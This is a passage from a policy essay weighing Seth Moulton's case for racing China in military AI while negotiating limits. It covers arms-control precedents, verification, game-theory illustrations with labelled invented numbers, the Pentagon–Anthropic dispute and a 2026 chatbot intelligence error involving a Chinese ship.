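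But the ban on blinding lasers required little of the three countries. It still allows lasers that find range or dazzle temporarily, and blinding soldiers was never central to anyone's plans. Limits on autonomy would require more, because all three countries have made it central to theirs. Armies want autonomy most where a person would be too slow or out of contact, and a rule requiring a human decision would hurt them most in those same situations. In his interview with Rodriguez, Paul Scharre described a possible tipping point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to respond. An army that thought its enemy had passed that point would find the rule very hard to keep.

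The Geneva Conventions have no routine inspections. They rely on training, the threat of prosecution and reciprocity. Reciprocity is strongest for prisoners of war, because each side usually holds some of the other's. In a 2007 study of compliance in twentieth-century wars, the political scientist James Morrow found that reciprocity worked best when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. This supports Moulton's view that an imperfect agreement can help, provided each side can see what the other is doing.

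That is the hardest part with AI. A drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't can be the same machine with different settings. Moulton gives the example of Putin switching off a robot's concern for civilians, and a government could leave that switch on for inspectors and turn it off afterwards. Tamper-resistant logs might reveal what a weapon did, but armies would be reluctant to show them to an enemy. Inspectors could more easily check limits on things they can see, such as the number or size of armed drones, but Moulton has not asked for such limits.

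The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, a precedent Moulton doesn't cite, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. A treaty like that would produce the outcome Moulton fears, in which the United States follows the rules and its rival does not. He has acknowledged cheating only "on the edges" of agreements and, in his public remarks on AI, has not explained how he would detect more serious violations.

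### Whether a lead gives leverage

Moulton's argument also assumes that the United States must be ahead to set the rules. In the Globe article, he wrote that America's adversaries were adopting AI faster and "showing less concern for how it gets used", according to *Congressman Seth Moulton concerned US falling behind other countries* (2023). He told Politico that month that the country was "losing the leverage" to set international standards. At the 2025 hearing, he said regulation could succeed only if the United States won the race.

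The history of arms control gives this mixed support. The United States never had a greater lead than in 1946, when it alone had the atomic bomb. It offered to put atomic energy under international control and eventually give up its weapons, but the Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to stop its own program first. The two countries did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, after the Soviets had caught up. Each side could then accept a freeze without being left permanently behind.

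China has long refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear weapons until the United States and Russia, which have far more warheads, make deep cuts. If it also sees itself as behind in military AI, it may regard a treaty as an American attempt to lock in a lead.

The best historical support for Moulton's argument is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The Soviets had deployed new missiles aimed at Western Europe and had little reason to remove them until NATO began deploying its own in 1983. It is hard to negotiate with nothing to trade, but NATO gained its leverage by matching the Soviet missiles and then giving up its own, rather than by staying ahead.

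The Non-Proliferation Treaty also partly supports Moulton's case. Washington and Moscow, rivals of similar strength, drafted most of it together and then persuaded weaker states to accept it. The United States and China might be able to do the same with an agreement of their own. The record supports a weaker premise than Moulton's: a country that is far behind will struggle to shape the rules, but being far ahead may not help, and a lead helps in bargaining only if the country that holds it will accept limits on it.

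### How far the rules have got

In spring 2023 Moulton told Fox News that it didn't feel as if the United States was "even working on" an agreement. He overlooked the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department had released that February. It urged states to adopt sensible policies, including ultimate human control over nuclear weapons, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Promise and Peril of AI*. Nearly sixty states eventually endorsed it. But the declaration is not binding, its final version dropped the nuclear provision, and neither China nor Russia joined, so it was not the agreement among rivals that Moulton wanted.

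There was more progress on nuclear weapons. On 2 May 2024, a State Department official, Paul Dean, invited China and Russia to declare that humans would keep control of the decision to use them, as GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reported. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Peru that humans, not AI, should make that decision. This is the clearest support for Moulton's belief that the two rivals can agree on limits for the most extreme uses of AI. But the affirmation is only a sentence in each government's account of a meeting, with no means of checking compliance. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* treats it as "only the starting point", because AI can also enter the early-warning and command systems that inform a president's decision.

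A series of international summits on military AI has lost support from both powers. The United States and China endorsed a general call to action at The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and the United States and China declined. Rafael Reif, a former president of MIT, is among those who want Washington and Beijing to talk directly instead. In a Boston Globe article summarized by MIT News, he called for the two governments to agree on red lines for where AI "must never be applied".

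The oldest effort is at the UN in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty to which states added a ban on blinding lasers. In 2019, its expert group on autonomous weapons agreed on guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons, but could not agree on whether to turn the principles into new law.

On 21 November 2026, after an all-night session, the convention's 128 parties agreed to start drafting rules, with a target of 2028. The mandate is "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may or may not be binding. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) treated the result as a step forward, while Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), drawing on the Guardian, called it a collapse. Ziegler's title, *Geneva talks on autonomous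 weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), is perhaps the fairest description.

Most governments wanted a stronger agreement. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding one, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led an effort to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the watering down of the agreement to opposition from large arms producers "like the US, Russia and Israel". Moulton wanted America to lead the drafting of a treaty so that China and Russia would not set the terms, but in Geneva the US government joined Russia in resisting a binding one. Because the talks require consensus, either the United States or Russia can still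 block the final text.

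## Whether racing and restraint can go together

Moulton wants the United States to speed up and negotiate at the same time. Even if all five of his premises were true, the two efforts could still interfere with each other. China might conclude from American speed that no agreement is worth having, or the rules might slow American forces without slowing China's.

The commentary *AI race considerations in a report by the U.S. House Committee* criticizes the 2020 task force report by name. The other critics discussed here object to the Pentagon's policies or to the idea of an AI race in general, and are not responding to Moulton.

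### The security dilemma

When one state takes steps to protect itself, a rival can feel less safe and respond in kind. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Suppose the United States fields thousands of autonomous drones to defend Taiwan. Chinese planners can't be sure the drones are only for defense, so they build more of their own. American planners then see the Chinese drones as proof that they were right to hurry. Both countries end up spending more without becoming safer, even though neither wanted a war.

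The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell a rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones. Military AI seems to meet the second condition, because the same software can guide a drone that defends a beach or one that attacks it. It is still unclear whether military AI favors attackers.

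The task force itself reasoned this way when it explained American investment in military autonomy by saying that adversaries were certain to invest too. Chinese planners could use the same argument about the United States to justify their own investment.

The commentary largely agreed with the task force about China's growing power, but questioned whether the United States should respond by taking more risks. It called for more work on avoiding "Red Queen races", in which each side runs faster only to stay level, and treated the report's language as a warning of more heated races to come. It suggested studying how rising and declining powers had lived together peacefully, and working out how arms reduction treaties could apply to AI.

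The brief, self-described "quick and dirty" commentary is somewhat unfair to the task force. It quotes the proposal for a global agreement on AI but never discusses it, although its writer wanted a treaty. The task force also recommended extending New START and negotiating a successor. Still, the writer had a point about the imbalance, since the task force described in some detail how to win the race but hardly discussed how to keep it under control.

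The Friends Committee on National Legislation (FCNL), a Quaker lobbying group, makes a related complaint in *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026). In it, Allen Hester objects to a "dangerous arms race narrative" about China, which he sees as the political argument for spending more on AI and autonomous weapons. He connects this haste with an American strike in February 2026 on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 168 people. Early reporting suggested that overreliance on AI may have been partly to blame, but the official investigation was still under way when he wrote in November.

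Hester is right that fear of China can be used to justify almost any program. But China has its own reasons to want military AI, including the inexperience of its commanders, so it might not slow down just because the United States did.

Allison McManus proposes a more limited remedy in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October 2026. She wants Congress to write protections for safety, ethics and legal obligations into the fiscal year 2027 defense bill. Moulton considers domestic rules insufficient because they don't bind China. Such rules could still help his treaty, since a foreign government has more reason to trust a limit in American law than one the next defense secretary can cancel.

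### An illustration with invented numbers

Whether a race rules out an agreement depends on what each side wants most. In the tables below, the United States and China each choose either to limit their military AI or to race. The scores are invented for illustration. Higher is better, and the American score comes first.

In this version, each side gains most by racing while the other holds back:

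| | China limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US limits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China limits, the United States scores 4 by racing and 3 by limiting. If China races, the United States scores 2 by racing and 1 by limiting. Racing scores higher either way, and China faces the same choice, so both race and score 2, though both would score 3 if both limited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each side does best by breaking its promise while the other keeps it.

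Now suppose both governments fear that an unrestrained race could start a war by accident. Racing alone is then worth less to each of them than mutual limits:

| | China limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US limits** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here the United States does best by limiting if China limits and by racing if China races. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate but needs assurance that the other will too. If *p* is the chance that China limits, the expected payoff to the United States is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from limiting and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. The two are equal when *p* is one half, so limiting is better only if Washington thinks China is more likely than not to do the same.

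The US–China race probably includes both stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas. Neither government gains much by letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, so that problem resembles a stag hunt, and Biden and Xi managed to reach an agreement on it. Autonomous drones look more like a prisoner's dilemma, because an army could win battles if it had them and its enemy did not.

Moulton believes an American lead would provide leverage. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lead helps only if the United States can spot cheating quickly and start racing again. Otherwise, China would still gain by racing while the United States held back. If the United States can respond quickly, China's realistic choice is between mutual limits, worth 3 to China, and mutual racing, which a strong American lead might cut from 2 to 1, so China has a good reason to sign.

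The same lead also makes racing more attractive to Americans. If it raises their score for mutual racing from 2 to 3.5, they will prefer the race to a treaty worth 3. Moulton's strategy therefore requires a lead big enough to worry China but not so valuable that Washington refuses to trade it away. It also requires a way to catch cheating.

In the stag hunt, an American lead can make mutual restraint harder, because Chinese leaders would have more to fear from limiting their own forces while a much stronger United States raced. If that outcome is worth −2 to them instead of 1, and the other scores stay the same, they need to be 80 percent sure of American restraint instead of 50 percent. The United States would have to offer more reassurance as it pulled ahead, through binding limits on itself or some form of inspection. This is a good reason for Moulton to want talks before the technology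 improves, but it also makes American conduct at home more important than he has suggested.

### Whether rules would slow the United States down

Other critics worry that the United States will lose its lead if it shows restraint. Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, raised this concern at the June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, immediately after Moulton had asked his questions. He said safety and speed seemed to him "conflicting values" and asked Jack Clark of Anthropic how much getting safety right might hurt America's chances of winning.

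Clark said there had been no trade-off so far. He compared AI to cars, which people buy partly because they have airbags and seat belts, and argued that safer American products would win more customers from China. Johnson wanted to believe him but pointed out that resources are scarce. He then asked Thomas Mahnken whether giving safety too high a priority could reduce speed. "Absolutely", Mahnken replied. He worried more that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that could go wrong.

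Clark's and Mahnken's claims are largely compatible. Mahnken agreed that *too much* safety would slow the country down, which is hard to dispute, while Clark was talking about commercial markets. Clark's comparison applies only partly to weapons. Soldiers want reliable equipment as much as drivers do, but a driver pays for an airbag to protect himself, and many limits on weapons protect people on the other side. An army may have to give up some speed to observe those limits, so their supporters have to argue that the protection is worth the delay.

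Moulton did not respond to Johnson, but his likely answer is clear from his remarks a few minutes earlier. After Mahnken warned against both leaving AI to the free market and regulating it too heavily, Moulton said that "obviously we need to have a balance between the two." He asked for norms on the "extreme-edge cases" where AI can be most dangerous. Such narrow norms would leave the armed forces free to use AI for maintenance, logistics, translation and most intelligence work.

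This is a reasonable answer to Johnson, but a ban on killing without a human decision would still restrict autonomy where it offers the most military advantage. Narrow rules also leave much uncovered, as an incident with a Chinese ship in 2026 showed.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude was the first AI model the department used on its classified systems. The company loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited Claude's use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court record in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

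On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to accept. Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* reports that Hegseth threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would largely shut it out of defense work, and that the Pentagon might also invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to adapt its model to military needs. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the Pentagon would be treating Claude as a danger to the armed forces while insisting that they needed it.

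Amodei refused on 26 February. President Trump then ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, as Fortune (2026) reported, while the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran. Hegseth formalized the supply-chain designation on 3 March. By September, the Pentagon's technology chief was saying that 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026) in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

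Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, and Anthropic said it was considering further review. The judges were deciding whether procurement law allowed the exclusion, not whether Anthropic's limits were wise. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers had filed a brief supporting the company, according to the list of briefs in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

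The Pentagon has a fair argument that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how armies fight. A supplier's terms are a weak safeguard, because the military can buy from someone else. Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, made the same point to Axios before the deadline. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, blamed Congress for not setting clear limits on AI in lethal weapons.

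The dispute weakens one of Moulton's assumptions. At the 2025 hearing, he said he was much less concerned about American compliance with norms, and told a panel that included Clark, "You are all doing that on your own." Eight months later, the Pentagon began to expel Clark's company for keeping a limit very close to Moulton's own, that a machine should not kill without a human decision. The demand for "any lawful use" came in the same month as Hegseth's strategy for faster adoption. The push for speed did override a rule in this case, although a different defense secretary might have pursued speed and kept the rule.

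It is less clear that Anthropic's limits would have slowed the military. Because the Pentagon refused the limits, it had to replace its main classified model during a war. Pentagon officials could answer that depending on a supplier who might object to a mission would have been worse.

It is unclear whether Moulton took a position. A staff member told Axios that the House Armed Services Committee, on which Moulton sits, was following the dispute but had not weighed in (*Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash*, 26 February 2026).

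The next day, Ed Markey, who later beat Moulton in the Senate primary, wrote to Hegseth with Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. In the letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they called the threats a "chilling abuse of government power" and wrote that "life-and-death decisions to use deadly force must remain in human hands". They described Anthropic's two limits as "baseline guardrails" that the government should itself require, and asked the Pentagon to negotiate enforceable safeguards with all its AI contractors.

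Markey and Moulton want similar limits on autonomous weapons but argue for them differently. The senators' letter never mentions China. The senators ask the United States to accept limits whatever other countries do, because the limits are right and because the Constitution protects Americans from surveillance. Moulton starts with China and worries about America falling behind. Markey's approach does nothing about Chinese weapons, but it deals with the problem that arose in 2026, when the U.S. government resisted a limit.

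### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, drawing on four anonymous sources.

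*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes CNN's reporting that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format seems to have made the mistake look authoritative. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the evidence and called off the operation.

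One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since China could have answered a boarding with a protest. The United States has also made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 it accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and the ship spent weeks at sea before an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. The accusation infuriated China but did not lead to fighting.

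Even so, the 2026 case is good evidence that hurried adoption carries risks for both countries. CNN's sources described a decentralized push in which different parts of the government use different tools, with no single standard for checking their output. One source said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster" (quoted in Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). A Pentagon official told Ornedo that the department doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning.

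Neither of Moulton's two limits would have prevented the mistake. No weapon acted without a human decision, and nobody had programmed the chatbot to ignore the laws of war. The chatbot was doing office work, which his narrow rules would not cover. His proposal to let the services adopt AI separately and compete could make such mistakes more likely, unless they all had to check AI-generated intelligence the same way.

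The incident also suggests that human decision-making is a weaker safeguard than Moulton implies. People were in charge throughout, and they nearly acted on the chatbot's answer before others caught the error. At a Washington hearing on 16 September, two days before CNN published its story, critics warned that AI could pick targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A rule requiring human approval would need to give the person enough time and information to say no.

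But accidents like this also improve the chances of an agreement. China and the United States both lose if a chatbot's mistake leads to shooting, so both have reason to want a hotline for AI incidents or a shared practice of checking before boarding a ship. Such measures would be much easier to negotiate than limits on autonomous drones, and neither country would have to give up a weapon.

### Moulton's record in Congress

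Moulton's votes are a poor guide to how he has balanced speed and rules. Congress makes most of its policy on military AI in the annual defense authorization act, a huge bill that members vote for or against as a whole. The act for fiscal year 2025, for example, promoted AI in several ways and also declared that its use should not weaken human control over nuclear weapons. Moulton sits on the strategic forces subcommittee, but that doesn't show that he wrote the declaration.

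Moulton's detailed proposals would mostly help the United States move faster. The task force's requirements for weapons programs and its spending targets are specific enough for lawmakers to write straight into a defense bill. The task force also proposed a treaty based on well-known precedents, but it didn't specify a mechanism, and at a 2025 hearing Moulton was still asking witnesses what the treaty's essential norms should be. He also defended the freedom of states to regulate AI at that hearing, but he was talking about civilian uses.

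Part of this imbalance comes with his job, since only the president can negotiate a treaty and only the Senate can approve one. The House can still fund research on verification, require the administration to report on talks with China, or turn parts of Directive 3000.09 into law so that a defense secretary can't rewrite them alone. Provisions like these would be a fairer measure of Moulton's commitment to restraint than the lack of a treaty. The defense bill for fiscal year 2027 is probably the last one he can shape before he leaves office.
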